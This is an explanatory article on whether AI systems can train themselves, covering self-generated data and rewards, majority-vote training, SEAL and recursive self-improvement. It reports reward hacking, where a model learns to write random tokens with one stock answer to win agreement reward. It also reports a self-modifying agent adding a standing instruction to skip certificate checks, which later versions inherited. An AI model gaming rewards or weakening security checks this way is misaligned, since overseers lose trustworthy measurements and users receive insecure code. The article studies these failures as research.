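# Can AI systems train themselves, and what changes inside them when they do?

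## What does it mean for an AI system to train itself?

In self-training, an AI model helps produce its own update by supplying the practice problems, the answers, the grades for those answers, or the instructions for the update. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have done each of these in published experiments. AI companies also have them write code that trains later models, and in newer work a language model directly changes the numbers inside a neural network.

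Tests can show whether a model got better, but they are much worse at showing what changed inside it. A model may score higher because it gained a skill or because it uses an old skill more reliably, and the two look alike from the outside.

### How training changes a model

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. A large language model has billions of them. The model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words), performs multiplications and additions through a stack of layers, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Training changes the weights but not the layout of the calculation.

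To know which way to change them, one needs a measure of error, the loss. The gradient is then a list of slopes, one per weight, each giving how fast the loss rises when that weight goes up a little. A gradient step moves every weight against its slope:

new weights = old weights − step size × gradient

A very small network might have a single weight, 3, that multiplies its input. For an input of 2, the network outputs 6, but the right output is 10. The squared-error loss is (6 − 10)² = 16. The slope of the loss with respect to the weight is 2 × (6 − 10) × 2 = −16, so raising the weight will lower the loss. With a step size of 0.05, the new weight is 3 − 0.05 × (−16) = 3.8. The output becomes 7.6 and the loss falls to 5.76. More steps bring the weight close to 5. Training a language model repeatedly adjusts billions of weights at once in the same way, and it leaves no record of what any of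 the changes is for.

Pre-training comes first and uses the most text. The model predicts the next token in web pages, books and code. The loss for each token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so it is 1.39 if that probability was 25% and 0.69 if it was 50%. Post-training then shapes the model's behaviour or improves its skills. It includes imitation of example answers and reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, something scores them, and the update makes high-scoring answers more likely.

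In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program scores each answer by comparing the final number with the known solution or by running the model's code against tests. Suppose a model tries a maths problem eight times and the program marks two answers correct. The rewards are 1 for those two and 0 for the rest, averaging 0.25. A common method subtracts this average from each reward, so each correct answer scores +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. The gradient step then raises or lowers the probabilities of each answer's tokens in proportion to its score. If all eight answers are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A program that checks only the final answer rewards a lucky guess as much as sound reasoning.

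### Who supplies each part of the loop

A training loop of this kind needs problems, answers, a reward, an update rule, code to run the loop, and someone or something to decide whether to keep the result. "Self-training" can mean the model supplies almost any subset of these. The table gives typical arrangements, though individual experiments differ.

| Part of the loop | Ordinary RLVR | Model makes its own data and rewards | Coding agent trains another model |
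|---|---|---|---|
| Problems | People, from existing collections | The model | People set the task; the agent may gather data |
| Answers | The model | The model | The model in training, or the agent |
| Reward | A checker that people wrote | The model, sometimes with an outside checker | A benchmark that people chose |
| Update rule | People | People | The agent, within limits |
| Training code | People, often with AI help | People, often with AI help | The agent |
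| Decision to keep | People | People, or a rule they wrote | People, or a rule they wrote |

Ordinary RLVR is already self-training in a weak sense, because the model learns from answers it wrote. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition, in which the training loop must run without continuous human supervision and each round must build on the one before. The definition still allows outside teacher models, verifiers and reward models. That is reasonable as engineering, but some of a "self-improved" model's gain can then come from a stronger teacher, so a reader has to check whether one was used.

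How much a model improves by training itself depends heavily on the source of the reward. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers and ranked reward signals from formal verifiers, such as a program that checks proofs, down to a model's unaided opinion of its own work. They observe that demonstrated self-improvement is strongest at the top of this ranking and weakens further down. This is to be expected, because a proof checker does not share the model's mistakes. When a model grades itself, the same mistakes affect the grades, and training on them can make the model more confident in an error.

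People usually still decide whether to keep a new version, even when every earlier step is automated. *CARE* (2026) describes a training system for customer-service agents that reviews past work, attributes errors and trains the model without human help, but a new version reaches production only after passing evaluation and deployment gates. Chen and colleagues call this arrangement "human-on-the-loop" and place nearly all of the 1,250 papers they classified in that category. Keyword rules sorted the papers and a single annotator corrected the results, so the count is approximate. It also leaves out work that the large laboratories have not published.

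Keeping whichever of twenty trained versions scores best on a hundred-question test can mislead, because some of the winner's lead will be luck. Measuring the gain reliably therefore requires held-out problems, which played no part in training or in choosing the version to keep.

### Four different claims

Talk of AI that trains itself runs together four claims, and people often offer evidence for one as if it supported another:

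1. A model makes its own training data or reward.
2. A model writes code or runs experiments that train another model.
3. A model edits weights directly.
4. Each improved system makes the next improvement better.

A model that generates its own training data or rewards changes the inputs to the gradient step but not the step itself. In SEAL, for example, a language model writes its own training examples and update instructions, and an ordinary gradient step then updates its weights. If this succeeds, it shows that the model can produce useful training material.

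Writing training code is a different job, and often isn't self-training, because the model that writes the code and the model it trains are usually separate networks. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the Associated Press that people have for years used one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next (*Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, Los Angeles Times). Faster coding can speed up a laboratory while people still choose what to build. Zitong Yang, who wrote his Stanford dissertation on self-improving AI, told Schlak (2026), in *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?*, that humans still pick which part of the code an AI should improve, and that the real gap is verification, since models are not yet good enough at judging their own results.

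In weight-space programming, a language model reads, changes or writes a network's weights through reasoning and code instead of gradient descent. If an edit works, and works better than random edits of the same size, that is evidence that the model can work out something about what particular weights do. A model doesn't need this ability to generate its own training data or write training code.

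The compounding claim, the last of the four, is the one that gives recursive self-improvement its name, and none of the others implies it. A model that trains on its own answers and gains five points, then two, then nothing has improved itself repeatedly, with no compounding at all. Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, put the difference in symbols. A learning system 𝒜 turns experience E and an inductive bias B into a policy h, its way of behaving:

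h = 𝒜(B, E)

The inductive bias, B, is whatever makes the learner prefer one policy to another when both fit the data. In conventional machine learning, people usually specify B in advance. A self-improving system revises B using an update function, U. It becomes recursive when it also revises U and uses the new U in later rounds.

Hyperagents, a system that Pu and colleagues discuss, modifies an agent's instructions and code. Its "meta-agent" can rewrite both the agent that does the tasks and its own procedure for improving that agent. This process also passes on mistakes. In an experiment by Roesner and Kohno, the practice tasks used self-signed security certificates, and the meta-agent added a standing instruction to skip certificate checks. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on harmless new tasks, even after further rounds on a clean benchmark.

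Showing that a revised improvement method, U, caused faster progress requires a controlled comparison. Pu and colleagues propose paired continuations, in which some copies of a system continue with the old method and others with the new one, on matched budgets. Without such a comparison, a rising score could be due to more computing time or more rounds.

### From Good's argument to AlphaGo Zero

The idea of compounding improvement predates any system that could attempt it. In 1965 the British mathematician Irving John Good published *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* reproduces his argument. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine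 could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

The argument starts with a machine that already surpasses people at everything. It leaves open two things that matter, how much better each design is and how long each generation takes. *Recursive self-improvement*, an entry on LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate took place, claims that an agent able to improve its own ability to improve will make exponentially larger gains at each step. This is true only if improvements don't get harder to find as the agent improves. If each version is 10% better at finding improvements but the next improvement is 20% harder to find, the gains shrink.

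*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical treatment of the feedback loop, examines how long each generation takes. It shows that capability can become infinite at a finite date only if the time per generation falls rapidly towards zero. If every generation takes a year and doubles capability, growth is exponential, which is fast but finite at every date. For capability to become infinite, infinitely many generations must fit into a finite period, with the first taking a year, the next six months, the next three, and so on. This condition is hard to meet because training runs and experiments take time. Growth can also be faster than exponential and still remain finite at every date.

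In 2003, Jürgen Schmidhuber first proposed the Gödel machine, a design for a program that improves itself while avoiding bad changes. The program may rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that does the rewriting, once it has proved that switching to the new code will bring more expected reward than continuing to search for something better. This requirement provides a strong guarantee, but it can also rule out useful changes, because Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that some true statements have no proof in a given formal system. As Schlak notes, such proofs are hard to construct in practice, and nobody has built a full Gödel machine.

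Today's self-modifying agents replace the proof with a test. They edit their own instructions or code and keep whichever version scores higher, as *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026) describes. This made the idea practical but gave up the proof's guarantee, which held for everything its axioms covered. A higher score shows improvement only on the test itself. *ParetoRSI-Gym* cites work in which agents tuned on one set of tasks kept only part of their gains on tasks they had not seen before.

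A game provides about as good a test as possible. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind presented in 2017, learned Go without using any human games. Briefly's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* reports that it played itself millions of times and within days could defeat the earlier AlphaGo versions that had beaten the world's best human players. Its network estimated good moves and the likely winner. A search then looked ahead from each position and usually found better moves than the network had proposed. Training then adjusted the network to better predict the search's preferred moves and the game's actual result. A stronger network made the next search stronger, which gave the network better moves to learn from.

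AlphaGo Zero did this within narrow limits. It generated its own practice games, but people supplied the update rule, the code and the rules of Go, which determined every reward without error. In the terms of Pu and colleagues, it never revised its U. Self-training is harder for language models because most of the tasks people give them have no fixed rules for deciding which answer is best.

### What companies mean by recursive self-improvement

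Leading AI companies define recursive self-improvement differently, according to an Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times. Some count any contribution by AI to improving models, which has been happening for years. Others reserve the term for AI that does this work fully autonomously, which nobody has achieved.

Anthropic defines recursive self-improvement (RSI) strictly. In its *When AI builds itself*, the term refers to a system that can autonomously design and develop its own successor, and the company writes that it is "not there yet". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports "progress toward RSI" without defining the term, and notes that people still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale or deploy a system. Elsewhere, OpenAI has written of "early signs" of RSI in today's systems, a line that *RSI Is the New AGI* quotes. The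 two companies may disagree only about what the term means, not about the facts.

Journalists and academics also use the term in other ways. Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* (2026) applies it to models that keep learning after their makers have finished training them. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) applies it to AI that repeatedly helps build more powerful successors with minimal human guidance. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026), a survey of methods, requires only that a system take part in modifying itself, keep the changes and use the revised version afterwards. An agent that saves a note to its own memory could meet this definition without any change to its weights.

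Chen and colleagues make a distinction that is more useful for interpreting experiments. Bounded self-refinement improves a system against a fixed outside standard, while open-ended recursive self-improvement also changes the standard or the process of improvement. They found almost nothing in the published literature that does the latter without human review. Observers can accept all of this and still disagree about what is happening in current research. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, records that some see the early stages of Good's loop in today's AI-assisted research, while others see only people using tools in workflows that people still direct.

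### Looking inside a model

However training comes about, it changes the model's weights, and interpretability researchers have a few tools for finding out what those changes did. Most of these tools work on hidden states, the vectors (lists of often thousands of numbers) that the model computes for each token at each layer. Each layer adds its output to a running sum called the residual stream.

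Single numbers in a hidden state rarely mean anything on their own, because each takes part in many unrelated computations. Researchers therefore look for features: directions in the space of hidden states that tend to be active for one recognisable kind of content, such as French text or a step in a calculation. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that searches for such directions. It turns a hidden state into a long list of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the hidden state from that list. Its training penalises both the error in the rebuilt state and the total strength of the active features:

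loss = (size of the rebuilding error)² + λ × (sum of feature strengths)

λ sets how strongly the training favours having few active features over copying the model's state exactly. Afterwards, researchers read the passages where a feature is strongest and name it. The name is a guess, and the rebuilt state always differs somewhat from the original.

Finding a feature does not show that the model uses it; to show that, one has to intervene on it. For example, a model might sometimes write "wait, let me check" while doing sums, and a feature might be active only at those places. In a simplified version where hidden states have two entries, suppose the feature's direction is (0.6, 0.8). At one token the hidden state is (5, 2.5), so the feature's strength there is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 2.5 = 5.

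Steering adds the direction. Adding it twice gives (6.2, 4.1), and the strength rises to 7. Ablation removes the direction. Subtracting it five times leaves (2, −1.5), where the strength is 0. In both cases the model continues its calculation from the altered state, and the researchers watch what it writes. If it checks its work more often under steering and stops checking under ablation, the feature helps cause checking. These experiments don't show whether checking contributes to a better test score.

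### What would explain a gain

Suppose training raised a model's score on held-out problems from 40% to 60%. The model before training is the base model, and each copy saved during training is a checkpoint. A causal explanation of the 20-point gain has to pass three tests.

It must identify a change that occurred. Comparing the base model with the trained checkpoint, which researchers call model diffing, might show that the checking feature has become stronger or that the weights in certain layers have changed. This alone is weak evidence, since training changes many weights and some of those changes may not affect the score.

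Adding the change to the base model must then produce the gain. Researchers can steer the base model along the feature, or copy the altered weights of a few layers into it, and test it again. If the score rises from 40% to 55%, the change is enough to produce most of the improvement, but training may still have improved the model in a different way. Steering towards careful checking might help almost any model, including one that improved by learning to write its answers in the format the checker expects. Researchers therefore have to add the same amount of change that training produced.

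Finally, the gain must disappear when researchers remove the change from the trained model. Removing something general, such as whatever the model needs to read numbers, would also make its score collapse, but the base model's score would collapse too, so the result wouldn't explain the 20-point gain. A good experiment therefore makes the same cut in the base model and also tests the effect of removing a random direction of equal size. If the trained model falls back to about 40% while the base model's score barely changes and the random cut has little effect, the explanation has strong support.

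Real results can be partial, and the two interventions can give different figures. Adding a change might restore 12 of the 20 points while removing it eliminates 18, because the change works together with others that the base model lacks. Both figures would be correct, but neither would be the share of the gain that the change explains.

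## Can a model learn from data and rewards it makes itself?

A model can learn from data and rewards it makes itself. In short runs on maths problems, models have learned nearly as much from their own guesses at the answers as from a real answer key. Longer runs often go wrong because the model finds ways to earn reward without being right. All of these methods leave something outside the model's control, such as an answer key, a program that runs code or a body of human text, and the results depend heavily on what it is.

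### Learning from answers that pass a check

One of the earliest such loops for language models is STaR, the Self-Taught Reasoner, which Zelikman and colleagues published in 2022. It needs problems with known answers. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes it, the model writes out its reasoning for each problem, and the loop keeps only the attempts that reach the correct answer. Fine-tuning (further training on a small, chosen set of text) uses these attempts to make the model more likely to reason in similar ways. The updated model then tries the problems again.

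A problem that the model never solves adds nothing to its training set. STaR addresses this by showing the model the correct answer and asking it for reasoning that leads there. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) treats this step as the method's key insight. It provides training text for harder problems, but reasoning written to fit a known answer may not be reasoning that would have led the model to that answer. In STaR, the model writes all the reasoning, while people supply the problems, the answer key and the update rule.

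Self-rewarding language models, which Yuan and colleagues introduced in 2024, train without an answer key. The model writes several answers to a request and judges them itself, and its preferences between them become the training data. The method can therefore be used for tasks such as drafting a letter, where no answer key could exist. *SPADE* (2026) describes the aim as improving the model's writing and judging together. People still choose the update rule and the instructions for judging, but nothing outside the model checks whether the preferred answer was better.

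### Why judging has to be easier than answering

A model can learn from its own judgements only if it judges answers better than it produces them. Researchers call this difference the generation-verification gap. In Sudoku, for example, checking a completed grid is much easier than filling one in. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) credit Song and colleagues with formalising the idea and expect such gaps in mathematics, games and tasks with a clear goal.

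A little arithmetic shows why the gap matters. Suppose a model answers correctly with probability p, and its judge accepts a right answer with probability a and a wrong one with probability b. Among the accepted answers, the share that are right is

p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

If the model is right 40% of the time and the judge accepts 80% of right answers (a = 0.8) and 30% of wrong ones (b = 0.3), then 0.32 / (0.32 + 0.18) = 64% of the accepted answers are right. The model therefore trains on answers that are right more often than its usual output. If the judge accepts right and wrong answers equally often, the share stays at 40%, and if it accepts wrong answers more often, the share falls below that. STaR's answer key has a = 1 and b = 0, so every answer it keeps is right.

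The next round will probably fall short of the 83% that the formula gives when 64% is put back into it. That figure assumes the judge still catches 70% of the errors, but the first round trained away the errors the judge could catch. In the extreme case, where the judge always accepts some kinds of wrong answer and always rejects the rest, every error left after one round is of a kind it accepts, so the second round gains nothing. Further progress needs a better judge, or one whose mistakes differ from the model's.

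### Voting in place of an answer key

A model can also reward its own answers by checking which ones agree, without being asked to grade them. TTRL (Test-Time Reinforcement Learning; Zuo and colleagues, 2025) samples many answers to each question and treats the most common one as correct. Answers that match it get a reward of 1 and the others get 0, and an ordinary reinforcement learning step then updates the model. People supply the questions, the update rule and a program that compares final answers. The method only works for questions with short, definite answers, because two essays can both be good without matching.

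Suppose a model gives the right answer to a problem 40% of the time and each of four wrong answers 15% of the time. The model is usually wrong, but the right answer is still the most common, so it wins the vote in a large sample. Answers that match the vote get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0. Subtracting the average reward of 0.4 gives right answers a score of +0.6 and wrong ones −0.4, so training makes the right answer more likely. The generation-verification gap is wide here because the vote is almost always right, while a single answer is right only 40% of the time.

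If the model gives one wrong answer 45% of the time and the right one 35%, the same procedure strengthens the error. When the wrong answer wins the vote, it scores +0.55 and the right one scores −0.45. With 32 samples per vote, the right answer would still win about one vote in four by luck, but on average training pushes the model towards the mistake, and each push in that direction makes the next vote more lopsided. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) contains a proof, for a single question, that this kind of reward drives the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is correct.

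Contrary to this reasoning, voting has done more than make a model commit to the answers it already favoured. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) cites a TTRL run in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a maths model from Alibaba, went from 66.4% to 85.2% on the MATH-500 competition problems, scored on the majority answer from 64 attempts at each problem. Some majority answers must therefore have changed from wrong to right. TTRL trains on the test questions themselves, without their answers, so this is not a score on held-out problems.

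Wilson and colleagues explain this by looking at the whole batch of problems in an update. Each update adds up the gradients from many problems, which all change the same weights. For five models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, the researchers used the same sampled answers to compute two updates, one from votes and one from the true answers. They compared the updates' directions using the cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The cosine averaged only 0.5 to 0.6 for a single problem, but it rose as they added problems, and its estimated limit was 1, within error, for every model.

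The wrong votes cancel because they are wrong in different ways. A bad vote on a geometry problem might push the weights one way and a bad vote on a probability problem another, while the useful pushes have a direction in common. Across B problems, the sum of unrelated pushes grows like √B, while the sum of pushes that share a direction grows like B. Going from 25 to 100 problems therefore doubles the noise and quadruples the signal. In the first training batch of Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with no post-training, the majority vote was wrong on 76 of the analyzed problems. Wilson and colleagues estimate that the batch update still improved the model on 82% of these.

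Errors that share a cause don't cancel out. On a smaller Qwen model, flipping up to 30% of the true labels at random left the direction of the update intact. When the flips depended on response length, flipping 20% of the labels reduced the estimated cosine between the update and the correct one to 0.29, and flipping 31% made the update point away from the correct one. A model that labels data by voting among its own answers would have the same problem if many of those answers shared a misconception.

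Wilson and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B-Base twice, once on votes and once on true answers, with the same problems at every step. Each run lasted 20 update steps, with 256 problems per step and 16 answers per problem. They tested the models on MATH-500, which had almost no overlap with the training problems. Votes raised the accuracy of a single answer by 23.7 percentage points, close to the 26.2 points from true answers. The accuracy of the majority answer among 64 improved much less, from 74.7% to 77.2% with votes and to 84.5% with true answers.

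Most of the gain from voting therefore came from the model giving, on its first try, the answer that its majority vote would already have picked before training. Some of the gain also came from correcting wrong majority answers. Of the 134 hardest test problems, 66 had a wrong majority answer at the start, and 13 of those had a right one after 20 steps, about three times as many as fresh sampling alone would change. The model never trained on these problems, so the corrections came from training on others. However, all the training runs used one Qwen model, and Qwen models can gain even from rewards unrelated to correctness.

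### When agreement replaces correctness

Shafayat and colleagues ran a nearly identical voting method for much longer. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with 16 problems per step and 32 answers per problem, and tested it on held-out American competition problems. With two of their three training sets, training on votes worked about as well as training on true answers, and at its best the model was roughly twice as accurate as before training. With the third, a harder collection of 17,398 problems called DAPO, test accuracy rose for 400 to 600 steps and then fell steeply. Training on true answers kept improving the model past that point.

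The reward rose sharply just as accuracy fell. The model had learned to write essentially random tokens and then give the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. Because every sample agreed, the reward was perfect. This failure, called reward collapse, is hard to escape because when every sample gets the same reward, there is no learning signal to push the model back towards solving problems.

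This is consistent with the finding that wrong votes cancel, because giving one stock answer to everything is an error that every problem shares, and shared errors add up across a batch. Wilson and colleagues stopped after 20 steps, and even in that time the share of responses with a readable final answer fell from 84% at step 8 to 75%. Over the nine steps where they tracked voting errors, the errors accumulated slightly faster than random ones would. Their result explains why voting works at first, but doesn't show that it still works at step 500.

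Other reward signals that come from the model alone fail in a similar way. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) compared voting with confidence rewards, which are higher when the model gives high probabilities to its own words. All the methods first improved the model and then damaged it. How soon the collapse came depended mainly on the starting model and less on the training settings. The researchers attribute both the rise and the fall to sharpening, in which training amplifies the model's existing preferences. Sharpening helps as long as the model's confident answers tend to be correct.

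*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found that prolonged training was stable only when Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a model already specialised in maths, was trained on maths problems with rewards based on voting. With the same model and problems, rewarding confidence led to collapse after about 200 steps. Early gains from self-made rewards are therefore poor evidence of how a longer run would turn out, especially with a different model or subject.

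It is less clear how much damage a collapse does. *Co-rewarding* (2025) tested models on coding problems and general-knowledge questions before and after they collapsed on maths. After a collapse from voting, scores on these tasks were about the same as before. One explanation proposed in the paper is that the model exploits the reward only through its boxed final answer, and its reasoning stays largely intact. This is hard to reconcile with the random tokens that Shafayat and colleagues saw. Their model may have collapsed further, or different models may collapse differently.

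Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies:

- They stopped training at the peak, which they located with true answers for just 1% of the DAPO problems. The best stopping point was nearly the same for every test set.
- They took the votes once, from the base model, and kept those labels fixed. This prevented the collapse and gave similar accuracy. Wilson and colleagues are less encouraging about fixed labels, which in their measurements captured much less of the correct update than fresh votes did.
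- They trained on only the easiest third of the problems. The model then kept improving through three passes over the data and roughly matched training on true answers for the whole collection. Picking the problems where the votes agreed most worked too, and needs no answer key.

Very small sets of problems are also safer. When Shafayat and colleagues trained a model on the 30 questions from one competition, its answers to nearly every question became unanimous, it stopped receiving any training signal, and its accuracy held steady. It saw no new problems that could have rewarded it for giving the same answer to every problem.

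### Problems the model sets itself

Training on easier problems requires finding problems of the right difficulty, and two systems from 2025 had the model do this. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), one model both sets and solves programming puzzles. It writes a short Python program and an input, and a computer runs the program on that input. If the program is valid and safe and gives a consistent output, that output becomes the answer key. The model then has to predict the output, find an input that would produce it, or reconstruct a program from examples of its inputs and outputs. The Python interpreter, rather than the model, determines what is correct. The "zero" means that this training used no human-written tasks, although the base model had already learned Python from human code.

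R-Zero has no such referee. It starts two models from the same base, a challenger that writes problems and a solver that answers them. The solver learns from majority votes among its own answers, while the challenger gets the highest reward when the solver is about 50% confident. A penalty for repetition stops the challenger from writing one good problem over and over. Problems of middling difficulty are the most useful for training, but the challenger's reward also steers it toward problems that divide the solver most, where the majority vote is least reliable. Some problems divide the solver because they are ambiguous.

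Later systems bring back some data from outside the model. In *Dr. Zero* (2026), the solver uses a search engine to answer the model's own questions, so some of the evidence comes from documents the model didn't write. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) keeps R-Zero's loop but shows the challenger a few human-written examples. It then trains the solver on medium-difficulty problems, some written by humans and some by the challenger.

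In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested which external part matters most in a loop modelled on Absolute Zero. One model wrote Python programs and predicted what they would print. The researchers based the reward either on the program's real output or on agreement among 16 answers. They also switched on and off a filter that admitted only programs that ran and printed the same output on two runs. Before training, the model predicted 14% of outputs correctly.

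With the filter on, the model reached 71% when real outputs determined the rewards. It reached 67% when the solver was rewarded only for agreement, even in a run where the interpreter did nothing but filter the problems. With the filter off, all four combinations of rewards ended below 1%. Checking answers against real outputs didn't help, because the problem writer was rewarded more when the solver failed. It turned to programs whose output depended on arbitrary details, such as the order in which Python lists a set, so the problems had no stable right answer to learn.

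To separate the two causes of failure, Pu, Weng and colleagues repeated the experiment in a tiny artificial language where every program outputs exactly one integer. The model began at about 53%. Without the filter, the runs rewarded for real outputs ended at 50% and 58%, so they learned little but did not collapse. The runs rewarded for agreement fell to 38% and 18%. Rewards for agreement can therefore make a model much worse even on problems with a definite answer, whereas rewards for real outputs did so only on problems without one.

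Test scores gave little sign of trouble until the filter let through a large share of the faulty programs. Pu, Weng and colleagues compared runs in which that share differed. Accuracy on separate test problems of the same kind collapsed only in the runs where it was 40% or more. Trouble was visible at a much lower share in the gap between how much the solver's answers agreed and how often they were right. Late in training, this gap was 0.16 when no faulty programs got through and 0.44 when 5% did.

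Pu, Weng and colleagues conclude that a strict filter is enough to keep training stable, whatever the reward. Their evidence comes from two narrow tasks in which a computer can decide whether a problem is sound. To use this approach for questions about history or law, someone would first have to build the filter.

### SEAL: a model that writes its own study notes

All these loops reward the model for its answers. SEAL, introduced by Zweiger, Pari and colleagues in *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), instead rewards it for writing text that is good to learn from. They argue that the model's current ability to evaluate answers limits voting and self-judging, and they see more promise in learning from outside material. They compare SEAL to a student who rewrites lecture notes before an exam.

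SEAL has one loop inside another. In the inner loop, the model reads a passage and writes a "self-edit", which in the main experiment is a list of the passage's implications. Fine-tuning on the passage and this list produces an updated copy of the model. This step uses LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. The copy then answers questions about the passage without the passage in its prompt, so it has to rely on what the fine-tuning put into its weights.

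The outer loop teaches the model to write better self-edits. The model writes five self-edits for each of 50 passages. Zweiger and colleagues fine-tune three copies of the model on each self-edit, average the three test scores and keep the best self-edit for each passage. They then fine-tune the model itself on the 50 winners, which makes it more likely to write similar self-edits. Like STaR, this method trains the model on its own successful outputs, but it measures success by how well the copies score after fine-tuning on them. Zweiger and colleagues had first tried two standard reinforcement learning algorithms and found them unstable.

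The main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B and two rounds of the outer loop. The test covered 974 questions about 200 new passages from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. The right-hand column of the table shows results when the model learned all 200 passages in a single training run.

| Text used for fine-tuning | One passage at a time | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
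| The passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and the model's notes, before the outer loop | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and notes by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| Passage and the model's notes, after the outer loop | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Training on the passage alone had almost no effect. Training on the model's own notes helped a good deal, and the notes it wrote after two rounds of practice helped more. The comparison with GPT-4.1, a much larger OpenAI model, attracted attention because the small model's notes scored higher. For single passages, the lead is 0.7 points, which is a tie because chance alone moves a score by about 1.6 points with 974 questions. The 4.4-point lead in the other column is better evidence.

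In an appendix, Zweiger and colleagues report results from other instructions for writing the notes, without any outer-loop training. Asking for a long list of implications gave 49.3%, and asking the model to rewrite the passage in a few different ways gave 49.4%. Both beat the main result of 47.0%, so changing one line of the prompt could have produced a larger gain than the whole main experiment did.

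The outer loop still improved scores with the better prompts. It raised the rewriting prompt's score from 49.4% to 55.6%, the best result in the study. The long list gained only 2.5 points, from 49.3% to 51.8%, and lost a little in the second round, although Zweiger and colleagues put the benefit at roughly 6 to 11 points for every prompt. For the original prompt, the first round added 4.0 points and the second added 3.3, and they report diminishing returns after that.

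The other experiment used puzzles from ARC, in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Here the self-edit is a list of settings in which the model chooses how to make extra examples (by rotating or flipping the grids, for instance), the learning rate, the number of passes over the data and which tokens count towards the loss. Training with those settings produces a fine-tuned copy of the model, which then attempts the puzzle.

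Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, practised on 11 ARC puzzles and then wrote five self-edits for each of eight new ones. Of these 40 self-edits, 29 (72.5%) led to a correct answer, compared with 20% before the practice. Without any fine-tuning, the model solved none of the puzzles. With the best settings people had found, it solved all eight, because Zweiger and colleagues had chosen puzzles it could solve that way. The 72.5% therefore measures how well the model learned to pick settings and is not a score on ARC as a whole.

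SEAL needs a lot of computing time because every reward requires training and testing a copy of the model. This takes 30 to 45 seconds, far longer than checking a maths answer. One round on the SQuAD passages needed 750 copies and took about six hours on two high-end graphics processors. When Zweiger and colleagues used SEAL to update a model on one passage after another, its accuracy on the earlier passages gradually declined, though it did not collapse. SEAL has no protection against this forgetting, so it would need some before it could be used for a model meant to keep learning for months.

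People supplied the passages, questions and correct answers, and GPT-4.1 checked the model's answers against the correct ones. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) notes that although a self-edit could in principle be any program that changes the system, SEAL's self-edits can specify only training data and settings. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write its own test questions while the passage is still in its context. SEAL would then no longer need question sets written by people, but the model would control its own reward, which carries the risks already seen with voting.

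### Training on generated text

SEAL's notes always start from a passage that a person wrote. If each new model instead trains on text from the last one, the text can deteriorate over the generations. This is model collapse, which Shumailov and colleagues described in 2024. Each model loses whatever its predecessor happened not to write, and this can happen without any reward. Some researchers also use the name for the failure of voting, where the model instead drifts towards whatever is rewarded.

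Suppose 1% of documents mention a rare bird, and a model that has learned this rate perfectly writes 100 documents to train its successor. The chance that none of them mentions the bird is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. If that happens, the successor never learns about the bird and can't pass it on. As this process repeats, rare facts gradually disappear while common ones remain, until the text is fluent but has little variety.

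One way to guard against model collapse is to keep the original documents. Shafayat and colleagues list mixing in other data among the proposed remedies and cite Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), who let real and generated data accumulate instead of replacing old data with new. In the example, the bird stays in the training set as long as the human documents that mention it do. Model collapse is therefore mainly a danger for developers who discard their sources or can no longer tell human text from generated text on the web. Keeping the originals doesn't guarantee that the generated text is accurate or remove other traits that a model may pass on through what it writes.

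Yang (2026), in *Continually Self-Improving AI*, reports that a model with a limited human corpus improved its pre-training by generating additional text from that corpus, without help from a stronger model. Training still uses the human corpus throughout, so this isn't the closed loop that leads to collapse.

Shafayat and colleagues point out that we don't yet know whether the same process operates in reinforcement learning, because a model trained that way doesn't simply imitate its own text. A similar loss of variety does occur in repeated post-training. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026) recounts a 2024 finding called self-improvement reversal. Over several rounds, the model's first answers to familiar problems were right more often, but its answers became less varied and it did worse on unfamiliar kinds of problem. A team that tracked only first-answer accuracy on familiar problems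 would have missed both declines.

*When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) argues more generally that a closed loop cannot add information on its own. This is right, since a model that consults only itself can't find out who won yesterday's election. But this limit doesn't necessarily stop a model from improving. Before any outer-loop training, SEAL's model wrote notes using only a passage and what it already knew, and those notes still raised its recall from 33.5% to 39.7%.

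## Does such training add abilities or draw out existing ones?

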